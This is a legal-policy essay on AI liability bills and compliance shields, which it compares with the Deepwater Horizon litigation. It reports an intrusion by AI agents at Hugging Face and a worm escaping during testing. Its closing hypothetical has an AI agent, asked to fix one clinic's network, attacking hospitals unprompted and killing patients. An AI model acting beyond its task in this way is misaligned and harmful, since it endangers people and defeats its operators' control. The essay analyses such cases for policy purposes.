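Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Gabriel Weil, by then a law professor at the University of Houston, who warns that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". That is most plausible when the developer was careful, because victims of a careless developer can still try a negligence claim. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told the same panel as Mehta that traditional rules like negligence were a reasonable starting point.

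Two lawsuits over OpenAI's conduct are under way, though Hugging Face brought neither. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. In response, OpenAI has pointed to the technical report it published, its decision to slow development and a model it held back for safety reasons. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved.

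### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. The bill would classify the development, training and release of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, the same legal category as storing explosives. Developers would be liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". Because the bill covers training as well as release, it could apply to a worm that escaped during a test.

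The bill mentions compliance only in its findings, the opening statements that explain why a legislature is acting. According to the third finding, the settled rule is that someone who carries on such an activity is liable "without regard to fault, defect, or compliance with industry practice". The sections that create rights and duties contain no compliance defense. They do not need to rule one out, because compliance is mainly evidence of care, which is irrelevant under strict liability.

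The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot realistically prove negligence when the evidence about a model's design and training is held by the company that built it. It adds that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms that cannot test or fix the model. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The ARCH Act would void any contract that makes another company cover a frontier developer's liability under the Act.

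The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, whatever the disruption costs. Deaths and injuries can come from a single event or be added up across all of a developer's models over 12 months. A company with hundreds of millions of users could therefore reach the threshold through 100 unrelated deaths from bad medical advice, which would not count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53.

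This threshold creates the same kind of cliff as the one in Illinois's SB 3444, but in the victims' favor. Once a hundredth person dies, none of the families has to prove negligence or rely on another existing claim, as each would after 99 deaths. The first family to sue might have to prove that the developer's models had killed 99 other people.

Victims could collect their full damages from any frontier developer that helped build the model, a rule known as joint and several liability. Suppose Company A trains a model and Company B, another frontier developer, later adapts it. The adapted model causes $10 billion of harm, and a court finds B 70 percent responsible, but B has only $1 billion. Victims can collect the full $10 billion from A, which can then seek $7 billion from B but will recover at most $1 billion.

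Companies that only use or host the model would not be liable under the Act, and neither would universities or tool suppliers. They could still be sued under other laws.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numerical values that let anyone run and modify it, would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use or modified version for five years. If it published a model in 2027, a startup removed the safeguards in 2029 and a terrorist used the result in 2031, the original developer would be liable for all of the victims' damages. The startup would be exempt under this Act unless it had done its own frontier-scale training run.

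A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would probably treat the same case differently. It classifies frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, "except where a third party has substantially altered the model". Removing the safeguards might count as such an alteration. The original developer would then escape product liability but remain strictly liable under the ARCH Act.

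Unlike Trout's proposal, the ARCH Act does not cap liability or require insurance. Without insurance, victims might collect only what the liable developers own.

### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

Weil argues for strict liability and for a remedy aimed at disasters too large for any developer to pay for. When nobody fully knows how to make a technology safe, a company can avoid negligence by taking every known precaution and still expose the public to a serious risk. Strict liability also makes the company pay for harm from that remaining risk, which gives it a reason to look for new precautions or delay a release.

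For example, a developer might have a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing a $10 billion accident even after taking all known precautions. If courts always recognized its care, it would expect to pay nothing under negligence. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $10 million a year, so it would spend $3 million a year on research that halved the risk.

Strict liability alone does not solve the judgment-proof problem. Weil would therefore let courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become uninsurable disasters. These damages would reflect the harm that the developer risked but could not have paid for. A legislature would probably have to authorize such awards in cases without malice or recklessness.

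The developer in the earlier examples has $20 billion in assets and a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, so its expected damages are $80 million a year less than the expected harm. Suppose the same weakness in its models also has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $50 million accident that someone contains in time. If a court would add $8 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, the developer would expect to pay another $80 million a year (1 percent of $8 billion), which covers the shortfall. A measure that halved both risks would then save the developer about $50 million a year, roughly equal to the measure's benefit to society.

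The Hugging Face intrusion is the kind of case Weil has in mind. The ARCH Act would probably not apply because the harm was too small, but Weil's approach would take into account what could have happened if similar agents had attacked a hospital network or a power grid.

Such awards would be hard to set, because a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. If the true yearly chance in the example were 0.01 percent, the right award would be $800 million, not $8 billion. For a frontier model, nobody can yet tell that probability from the one assumed in the example. The $8 billion award would be 160 times the compensation, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses.

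A Rhode Island bill, S0358, takes a related approach to cases in which nobody at the developer was at fault. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, which criticizes the bill, a developer would be liable to injured non-users if the model's conduct would count as negligent or intentional in a person. A rebuttable presumption about the mental state behind that conduct means victims would not have to prove what the model "intended". Illinois's SB 3444 also compared a model's conduct with a person's, but did so to identify harms for which developers would be protected.

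### The liability bills in Congress

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc writes that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Proof of compliance would therefore probably be no defense to the new claim the draft creates, unless it makes an exception for developers that meet a standard.

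Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Chris Murphy (D-Connecticut) announced a narrower bill on October 1. According to MeriTalk, their AI Agent Accountability Act would make a developer criminally and civilly liable for hacking by its agents if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards and "knew, or had reason to know" that the agents could hack. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage through hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to block violations.

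The Hawley-Murphy test is close to negligence, so compliance would still matter. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers, the developer could show that it had followed a recognized security standard, and the court would have to decide whether that was enough. Hawley described his approach in different ways. At a Senate hearing the day before the announcement, he compared AI developers to manufacturers that have to pay for faulty products. In an op-ed that week, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that companies would be liable for designing agents "in a reckless fashion". Victims would find recklessness much harder to prove than a lack of reasonable safeguards.

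| Proposal | When a developer would be liable | What meeting a standard would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Its model causes catastrophic harm | Nothing | Model bill for states, July 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Its agents cause harm, even if it took reasonable care | Apparently nothing | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Its agents hack, it lacked reasonable safeguards, and it knew or should have known the danger | Help to show that its safeguards were reasonable | Announced October 2026 |
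| RISE Act | Immune for errors in professional use, with exceptions | Required disclosures earn the immunity | Introduced in the Senate, 2025 |

Hawley had already sponsored a broader bill in September 2025 with Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. Their AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and allow claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of warranty and strict liability, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. A March 2026 draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would similarly allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Support for more liability thus comes from both parties, though most of these bills cover harm of any size, not just catastrophes.

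### Over-deterrence, causation and open models

Opponents argue that stricter liability would slow American developers while China catches up. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares the Hawley-Murphy bill to making car manufacturers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) similarly warned that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy.

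The car comparison fits best when a criminal misuses a model and the developer could not reasonably have prevented it. It does not fit the Hugging Face intrusion, where OpenAI itself was running the agents. The Institute for Law & AI has argued in a statement to US senators that existing law will do too little to deter even misuse.

Strict liability also removes the cause of excessive caution in Calfee and Craswell's model, because a developer gains nothing from precautions that would only impress a jury. It could still drive useful developers out of the market, as in Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, especially small ones that cannot buy insurance.

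Causation is a harder problem for victims, and strict liability does not remove it. If a terrorist made a pathogen with the help of a model, laboratory manuals and a friend with a biology degree, the victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. The best evidence might be the developer's records of the conversations, so the ARCH Act only partly solves the problem of evidence hidden inside a company. The Act's joint liability would not help much if the terrorist had used unrelated models from two companies, because it applies only to developers that helped build the same model.

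Open models complicate causation further. Panelists at the October event that Keith covered said that liability may be harder to establish when several parties have modified an open-source model. The ARCH Act avoids this difficulty by holding the original developer responsible for everything foreseeable. But that developer cannot monitor how people use the model, restore removed safeguards or withdraw downloaded copies. Its surest protection would be to keep the model closed, so the rule could greatly reduce the number of open frontier models. That would be an advantage if open models are too dangerous to release, but a serious loss if their benefits outweigh the added risks, as Dean Ball believes is true of today's models.

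Ramakrishnan raises a different objection in the Yale Journal on Regulation, arguing that the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society depends heavily on them to find those risks. He therefore favors strong regulation in advance and regards liability alone as inadequate and in some respects "perverse".

The strength of this objection depends on the liability rule. Under the Hawley-Murphy test, a developer's own evaluation could prove that it knew its agents could hack. The test also covers developers that "had reason to know," which reduces the benefit of staying ignorant but probably does not eliminate it. Under strict liability, a developer pays whether or not it knew about the danger, so finding a risk does not increase its basic liability. Publishing the discovery might still help victims prove causation, and internal warnings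 could support punitive damages.

### The RISE Act's immunity for professional use

The RISE Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would instead protect developers that make certain disclosures. According to the text on Congress.wiki, they would be immune from civil liability for errors that arise when a "learned professional" uses their AI product to provide professional services. If a doctor relied on a model that misread a scan, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. The immunity would override state law, but it would not cover recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside the professional's work.

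The bill assumes that a trained person will check the model's output and answer to the client for mistakes. This is a reasonable basis for a shield in ordinary malpractice cases, if the professional can learn from the disclosures when not to trust the model. The assumption does not hold for most AI catastrophes, because no professional checks the model's output before an escaped worm or a terrorist's pathogen harms its victims.

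The bill could still affect some very large accidents. Suppose a dam fails and kills 60 people because a licensed engineer relied on a model's wrong calculation. If engineers count as learned professionals, the families could sue the engineer but not the developer, unless an exception applied. The engineer might carry a few million dollars of insurance. Disclosing a model's limitations would do less to prevent the accident than fixing them.

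### Federal safety rules and state law

Congress is also considering drafts that focus on safety duties. On June 4, 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released one called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require large frontier developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and undergo third-party audits, or face civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The Commerce Department could also set minimum quality standards. Together with the CLAIM Act, the draft would roughly follow Shavell's advice to combine a safety standard with liability for harm that occurs despite it.

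The June draft would suspend state laws on model development for three years but preserve general state law (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Ordinary negligence claims should therefore survive, but a state version of the ARCH Act might not, because it would be a law specifically about developing frontier models.

Anthropic confirmed on October 16 that it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and accept independent evaluation. The government could ask a federal judge to block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called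 the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill introduced in the House that summer.

Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The firm's summary mentions no protection from victims' lawsuits, and overriding those laws would not by itself end a negligence claim. But if the federal law displaced Illinois's annual audits, victims would have to rely on the federal evaluators' reports as evidence instead.

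### What the administration opposed and what the labs asked for

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged the House Financial Services Committee not to give AI labs "a blank check on liability". He said a liability exemption "is what they are asking for" (FedScoop, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Pringle's *Scott Bessent* (2026) reports that he said in a CNBC interview that the Hugging Face incident was the "responsibility of the OpenAI management".

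Bessent's account of the labs' request seems to have been wrong, at least for Anthropic. A few days before Bessent testified, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while companies worked on voluntary standards. The waiver concerned antitrust law, which can punish competitors for agreeing to limit what they produce. It would have let Anthropic and OpenAI discuss slowing down together, but people injured by either company's model could still have sued. OpenAI had supported the Illinois bill, which did contain a liability shield, but by May it had disowned that part.

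An antitrust waiver could still affect liability indirectly, because standards that rival developers wrote together would probably influence later negligence cases. Hawley objected to the waiver partly because he did not want the companies writing their own rules.

The administration's position also has a gap, since opposing an exemption does not make existing liability law adequate. Stanciuc reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing law works better than new rules, but the legal experts in the same article doubt that it covers agents acting on their own. Bessent's example was a lab that admitted a 10 percent chance of an "extinction-level event", after which nobody would be left to sue. He also wants more American open-source models, which the ARCH Act's rule on published weights would discourage.

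None of the federal proposals had become law by early November. Congress had recessed until after the midterm elections, and on November 9 Dickinson Wright wrote that no federal statute on liability for AI agents existed. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

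## Deepwater Horizon and the drafting of exceptions

Most compliance shields have exceptions. Dean Ball's plan withdraws protection from a developer that was grossly negligent, Illinois's SB 3444 withdrew it from one that was reckless, and Utah's cybersecurity law withdraws it from a company that ignored a threat it knew about. These exceptions determine whether victims can recover damages from a company that followed the rules and still behaved badly. No court has applied one to an AI developer, but litigation over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill tested similar exceptions at length.

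### The $75 million cap

Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a company that holds the lease for an offshore well must pay the whole cost of removing spilled oil, plus up to $75 million in damages to people such as fishermen and hotel owners. The company loses the cap if gross negligence, willful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety rule by the company, an employee or a contractor caused the spill. It also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or cooperate with the cleanup.

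A company that pays more than the cap can ask the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund to reimburse the excess, according to the Federal Register (2014). None of the AI liability shields proposed so far includes such a fund. Congress told the President to start adjusting the cap for inflation by July 2009, but the cap was still $75 million when BP's Macondo well blew out in April 2010.

### Why the cap did not limit BP

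On April 20, 2010, oil and gas surged up the Macondo well off Louisiana and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 men. Oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP was the main leaseholder, Transocean ran the rig, and Halliburton had cemented the well. More than 100,000 people and businesses eventually sued.

BP's chief executive called the cap largely irrelevant that May, according to Fox News. But Courthouse News reported that at a hearing in October, BP's lawyer did not deny that the company might use it. Within days, BP (2010) told the court that it waived the cap and had already paid claims "many times over" the limit. It denied any gross negligence and urged its partners to waive their caps. Under pressure from the Obama administration, BP had by then also set up a $20 billion compensation fund (Claims Journal, *BP Tells Court It Waives $75 Million Limit on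 Oil Spill Liability*, 2010), more than 260 times the cap.

BP waived the cap voluntarily, before any court had decided whether an exception applied, and probably had good commercial reasons. It needed the federal government's permission to keep drilling in the Gulf, and keeping the cap would have meant fighting over its own conduct to avoid paying shrimpers. A company close to bankruptcy would have less reputation to protect and more reason to keep its cap. Anadarko, which shared the lease, did not waive its cap when BP did.

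In 2015 BP settled with the federal government and five Gulf states for about $20.8 billion, including a $5.5 billion penalty under the Clean Water Act. The settlement was in addition to what BP had already spent on the cleanup and private claims.

### The misread pressure test

The courts eventually decided whether BP had been grossly negligent, because the answer affected its Clean Water Act penalty. Judge Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana set out the facts in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), which he issued after a trial without a jury.

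On the night of the explosion, the crew was about to replace the heavy drilling mud in the well with seawater. The mud held back the oil and gas, so the crew first tested whether the cement at the bottom would hold without it. Don Vidrine, BP's manager on the rig, declared the test a success, although he later told investigators that the readings looked "squirrely". Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer in Houston, told him by phone that the test could not count as a success with those readings.

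Vidrine and Hafle's call ended at 9:02 p.m., about 36 minutes before oil and gas rose past the seabed valves that could have shut the well. At 9:08 the crew paused for a different test, and at 9:14 Vidrine ordered them to resume. Hafle could have checked the readings on his computer and told the rig to stop, but did not. The first explosion came at 9:49.

Barbier used the ordinary definition of gross negligence, an extreme departure from due care or a failure to use even slight care. BP argued that the term meant something closer to recklessness. He found that BP's conduct met both definitions, because repeating the test would have cost very little compared with the disaster it could have prevented. As a separate ground, he found that a series of smaller careless acts added up to gross negligence, and he called three of them "profit-driven" decisions.

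The finding raised the maximum penalty from $1,100 to $4,300 per barrel of oil spilled. JD Supra put BP's exposure at up to $18 billion. At the lower rate, the maximum for the same amount of oil would have been about $4.6 billion. The finding did not lift the $75 million cap, since BP had already waived it.

Getting this answer took more than four years. The trial on fault began in February 2013, after a year's delay while BP and the private plaintiffs settled two class actions, and Barbier ruled on September 4, 2014. That November, he denied BP's request to amend the findings or hold a new trial, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2015) recorded in its ruling on the next phase of the case.

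The exception for breaking a federal safety rule was no quicker to resolve. One rule required an operator's cementing program to prevent fluids from escaping through the well into the sea. In 2012, Barbier held that breaching this rule did not lift the cap, reasoning that the rule amounted to a ban on oil spills and that almost any blowout would breach it. He reversed himself in 2014 after learning more about cementing.

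An AI law with this kind of exception could have the same problem. If a standard requires a developer to "prevent its agents from gaining unauthorized access", any successful break-in breaches the standard, and the liability shield disappears whenever the developer needs it. If the standard only requires the developer to run a test, a developer that runs the test and misreads it, as BP did, keeps its shield.

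A drafter also has to decide when an employee's misconduct counts as the company's. Barbier held BP responsible for Vidrine and Hafle's gross negligence under the Clean Water Act. He thought BP's conduct deserved punitive damages as well, but a 1989 appeals court precedent barred him from awarding them against an employer that had neither authorized nor ratified the misconduct. If an AI law leaves this point open, a developer could argue that an engineer's recklessness was not its own.

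### Who wrote the drilling standards

Skeptics of compliance shields expect industry standards to settle at a level that nearly every company already meets. The best evidence on this from Deepwater Horizon is the January 2011 final report of the presidential commission that investigated the spill. According to Rusch's summary, the report cast doubt on the safety culture of the entire industry.

The American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, writes many of the oil industry's technical standards and lobbies for the industry. The Interior Department, which regulated offshore drilling, had a history of adopting API's standards as formal regulations. In a chapter called *Changing Business as Usual*, the commission concluded that API's lobbying had compromised its standards. One industry representative said that API's proposals increasingly represented the "lowest common denominator",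 which the commission explained as a level that almost all operators could easily reach.

The commission gave several examples. API had led the campaign against a federal requirement for companies to run complete safety management systems, which Britain had adopted almost two decades before the United States. It had also opposed changes to incident reporting that would have helped identify risks. No federal regulation covered the kind of pressure test that Vidrine misread, and none set meaningful requirements for testing the cement.

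API replied on the day of the report with *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011), which quoted API's Erik Milito as saying that the commission had cast doubt on a whole industry after reviewing "a single incident". Van Ryan added that API had developed more than 235 standards for exploration and production, and that government regulations referred to 80 of them.

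The number of standards does not show how strict they were, and the commission looked beyond one accident. It counted 79 losses of well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009. It also found that from 2004 to 2009, workers' death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. This gap suggests that US standards were weak, but weak standards may explain only part of it, because European regulators also supervised drilling differently. The remark about the lowest common denominator is one person's opinion, though that person had little reason to embarrass the industry.

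The commission's findings are good evidence that a standard can stay weak when the people who write it also lobby for the companies that must follow it, but they do not show that this always happens. The commission described a counterexample, the US Navy's SUBSAFE program for submarines. From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost a submarine to non-combat causes about once every three years. It created SUBSAFE after one of these losses, and as of 2011 it had not lost a certified submarine. Under the program, the managers responsible for a ship's cost and schedule may choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved.

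The Navy loses its own ships and crews if its standards are weak, whereas much of the harm from a weak AI standard would fall on people outside the AI companies. A compliance shield would make this problem worse by reducing the damages developers pay for that harm. A legislature that wants a shield could therefore start by preventing the companies' lobbyists from influencing the standard.

### An exception for gross negligence

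Ball's plan and Connecticut's cybersecurity law both include an exception for gross negligence. Supporters want to protect careful companies from uncertain verdicts without protecting the worst ones. The exception also gives developers some reason to go beyond a weak standard, since they could still be liable for ignoring an obvious danger.

To use the exception, victims need evidence from inside the company. The case against BP depended on a phone call, computer records and what employees told investigators. An AI statute could require courts to let victims obtain internal records before ruling on the shield.

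A statute could also make the developer prove that the exception does not apply. An old law that limits a shipowner's liability to the ship's value after the accident works roughly like this. Once the victims prove negligence or an unseaworthy ship, the owner must prove that it did not know of the problem. Transocean tried to use this law after the spill and failed, partly because it knew its crews lacked training on the equipment that could have sent the gas overboard.

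More basically, meeting the standard may itself defeat the exception. A developer that spent $50 million following a recognized framework can argue that it used far more than "slight care". If courts accept that argument, the exception will almost never apply to the companies that qualify for the shield.

Barbier's ruling suggests that a company can be grossly negligent even if it has safety measures in place. BP had policies and engineers, and it had run the pressure test, but he found that a single uncorrected misreading of the result was gross negligence. He explained that greater danger requires greater care, using a judge's example from 1822. Briefly leaving a bag of apples unguarded in the street is at most ordinary negligence, but doing the same with a bag of jewels is gross negligence. On this view, a lapse that would be minor for a chatbot that recommends films could be gross negligence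 for a model that can attack power grids.

That would help victims of catastrophes, but it would give developers less certainty, because they could not know in advance what counts as gross negligence. Members of Congress gave conflicting definitions of the term when they debated the Oil Pollution Act, and the court was still choosing between definitions 24 years later. An AI statute should at least define gross negligence, and it could add that meeting the standard is evidence against it, but not conclusive evidence.

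### An exception for catastrophic harm

A legislature could instead end the shield above a certain level of harm. Ball offers this as an option, with $500 million in property damage as an example threshold. The main argument for it is that a standard is least reliable against catastrophes, because they are too rare to show whether it works.

Any threshold gives both sides something to dispute, as SB 3444's would have, and measurement can take a long time. In the Deepwater Horizon litigation, the parties needed a separate phase of trial, partly to establish how much oil had escaped. That phase ended in October 2013, and the court ruled in January 2015.

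A sliding rule would reduce the incentive to fight over a few million dollars. For example, the developer could be liable only for damages above $500 million. It would then owe $10 million for a $510 million accident and $1.5 billion for a $2 billion one. In the larger accident, each victim would recover 75% of their damages if the developer could pay.

Neither version gives developers certainty about the largest verdicts, which they fear most. Trout expects insurers to sell at most about $500 million of catastrophe coverage. A shield that stopped at $500 million would therefore protect a developer from losses it might be able to insure and leave it exposed to larger losses it could not. Ball worries that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back, and this exception would still allow such a ruling.

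The same exposure is also the exception's main benefit, because a rich developer that could lose $20 billion in a catastrophe has a reason to take precautions that the standard omits. But if courts judged those precautions badly, the exception could cause the excess caution that Calfee and Craswell describe. Because of that risk, a rebuttable presumption above the threshold is a reasonable compromise, provided that victims can rebut it with evidence that the developer was careless.

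### An exception for known risks

A developer's staff will sometimes know about a danger that the standard does not cover. A known-risk exception would remove the shield if the developer knew of a danger and could have reduced it but did not.

The case for the exception is strongest for AI because standards lag behind research. A developer that learns in March that its model can write a dangerous computer worm should not be able to defend itself in April by citing its compliance with a standard written the year before.

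The usual objection is that a company can avoid learning about a weakness. Suppose a developer has a liability shield worth $20 million a year. There is a 10 percent chance that its model has a certain weakness, which would cost $15 million to fix, and the developer could find out for $1 million. Investigating would cost it $2.5 million on average, because it would pay for the fix rather than lose the shield, whereas not investigating would cost nothing and let it keep the shield.

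Companies already have other reasons to ignore bad news. A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, reviewers hired by Transocean surveyed the rig's crew, and 46 percent of those who answered said some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Federal investigators had also found that BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005, did not encourage people to report bad news. If a company could also lose its liability shield because of a written warning, managers might discourage staff from writing one.

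One way for a legislature to reduce this problem is to make testing a condition of the shield. The developer in the example would then lose $20 million a year by not investigating, so it would pay the $2.5 million. *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Arnold, 2023) proposed legal duties to test models for abilities that criminals could misuse and for signs that a model might act on its own, with a qualified agency updating the duties as methods improved. Arnold did not write these proposals for a shield, but they would fit one. But somebody has to know what to test for, and a developer could run every required test and avoid the one that worried its engineers.

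A law could also count what the developer should have known. Under the old shipping law, courts judge corporate owners by what their managers ought to have known as well as what they did know. Barbier's definition of recklessness likewise covered someone who had "reason to know" the facts but did not appreciate the danger. This standard makes ignorance less useful to developers, but it also brings back the uncertainty about what counts as reasonable care, which a shield is supposed to remove.

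The law could also let a developer keep its shield if it fixes a weakness it finds or reports it to the certifier within 60 days, for example. A warning memo would then be much less dangerous to write. The developer would still have some reason not to look, because it would have to pay for the fix, but it would no longer risk losing the shield just because it had looked.

The exception also needs to define a known risk, since every frontier developer knows that criminals might misuse its models. If that general knowledge were enough, no developer would have a shield. BP knew that wells could blow out, and the court did not treat that alone as recklessness. It relied on the more specific fact that two employees knew the readings were wrong while there was still time to act.

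### One attack, two causes

A single case makes the differences between the proposals easier to see. Suppose a developer releases an AI agent that can find and repair security flaws in computer networks. The developer meets a recognized standard, holds a certificate and has published the documents that SB 3444 requires. Six weeks before release, an engineer's memo warned that the agent could break into hospital systems and recommended delaying release by two weeks to prevent this. The developer released the agent on schedule.

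The agent then shuts down hospital networks across the country. Sixty patients die, and repairing the damage costs $2 billion. If each family's claim is worth $10 million, the total loss is $2.6 billion. The developer has $20 billion in assets and could pay, so who bears the loss depends on the law.

In the misuse version, a customer directs the attack step by step, demands a ransom, and has no money when the police arrest him. In the unprompted version, a small software company asks the agent to fix one clinic's network, and the agent attacks the hospitals without instructions from anyone.

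Under ordinary negligence law, the victims can sue the developer in both versions, and the certificate is only evidence of care. In the misuse version, the developer would argue that the customer's crime broke the chain of causation, and Arnold warns that existing law may accept this argument. But because the memo described this kind of attack in advance, a jury would probably hear the case and could well find the developer careless for refusing a two-week delay. In the unprompted version, the developer has no customer's crime to blame, and the memo makes it hard to argue that the agent's behavior was unforeseeable.

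The software company might also be liable in the unprompted version if it had supervised the agent badly. It probably could not pay much, so the victims would focus their claims on the developer. Ball sees this as a flaw in tort law. His example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Anthropic and Alibaba. If Manus caused harm, he writes, Anthropic would be by far the easiest target, however small its share of the blame. Hospitals might be unable to recover purely economic losses, such as income from canceled operations.

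Ball's full shield covers misuse by others, so in the misuse version the victims recover from the developer only if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Their case would rest mainly on the memo, and hiding it from the certifier might count as deceit. If the legislature had adopted Ball's optional $500 million threshold, the developer would have at most a rebuttable presumption, which the victims could use the memo to overcome. In the unprompted version, the customer did not misuse anything. Ball's examples of harms outside the shield involve a developer's own use of its model, and he does not say what happens when an agent causes harm unprompted while a customer is using it. The plain meaning of "misuse" suggests that the shield would not apply and that the victims could sue for negligence.

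Under the March 2025 text of SB 813, the certificate defeats the claims in both versions unless the developer's misconduct was intentional. The memo shows that the developer knew of the danger, but not that it wanted anyone to be hurt, so the families and hospitals get nothing from the developer. In the unprompted version, the software company would probably be protected too, because a Senate committee read the bill as covering users of certified models.

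**SB 3444.** The 60 deaths are below this bill's threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the $2 billion in damage is above its $1 billion threshold if damage to a network counts as property damage. In the misuse version, the victims can sue for negligence because the shield doesn't apply when a person directs the attack and no biological or similar weapon is involved. In the unprompted version, the shield applies because the agent acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, so the victims have to prove that the developer was reckless. This is nearly the reverse of Ball's plan, which protects the developer when a customer misuses the agent.

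The ARCH Act, the Future of Life Institute's model bill, makes the developer strictly liable in both versions if the victims prove the agent caused the harm. The case qualifies because of the $2 billion in damage and the disruption of critical infrastructure. The certificate is no defense, and the victims do not need the memo to win compensation, although it could support a claim for punitive damages. The software company is not liable under the Act. Arnold's proposals would also make the developer strictly liable in both versions, because they cover attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from models that act on their own.

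| Rule | Customer directs the attack | Agent attacks unprompted | Effect of the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Developer pays if careless | Developer pays if careless; software company may share | Strong evidence of carelessness |
| Ball's full shield | Developer pays only if reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent | Developer probably pays if careless | Decides the misuse case |
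| SB 813, March 2025 | Developer pays nothing | Developer pays nothing | Almost none |
| SB 3444 | Developer pays if careless | Developer pays only if reckless | Decides the unprompted case |
| ARCH Act | Developer pays | Developer pays | Not needed for compensation |

When the outcome of a case depends on the memo, its wording matters a great deal. Suppose the engineers wrote only that "capable agents may create cybersecurity risks". The developer could fairly answer that this is true of every capable agent, and a court would probably not call the release grossly negligent. Suppose instead they wrote that the agent had broken into a simulated hospital network in 12 of 50 tests, and a manager read this before approving the release. That would resemble the call between Houston and the rig, with a specific warning, a cheap remedy and time to use it. A company that expected litigation would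 prefer its engineers to write the vague version.
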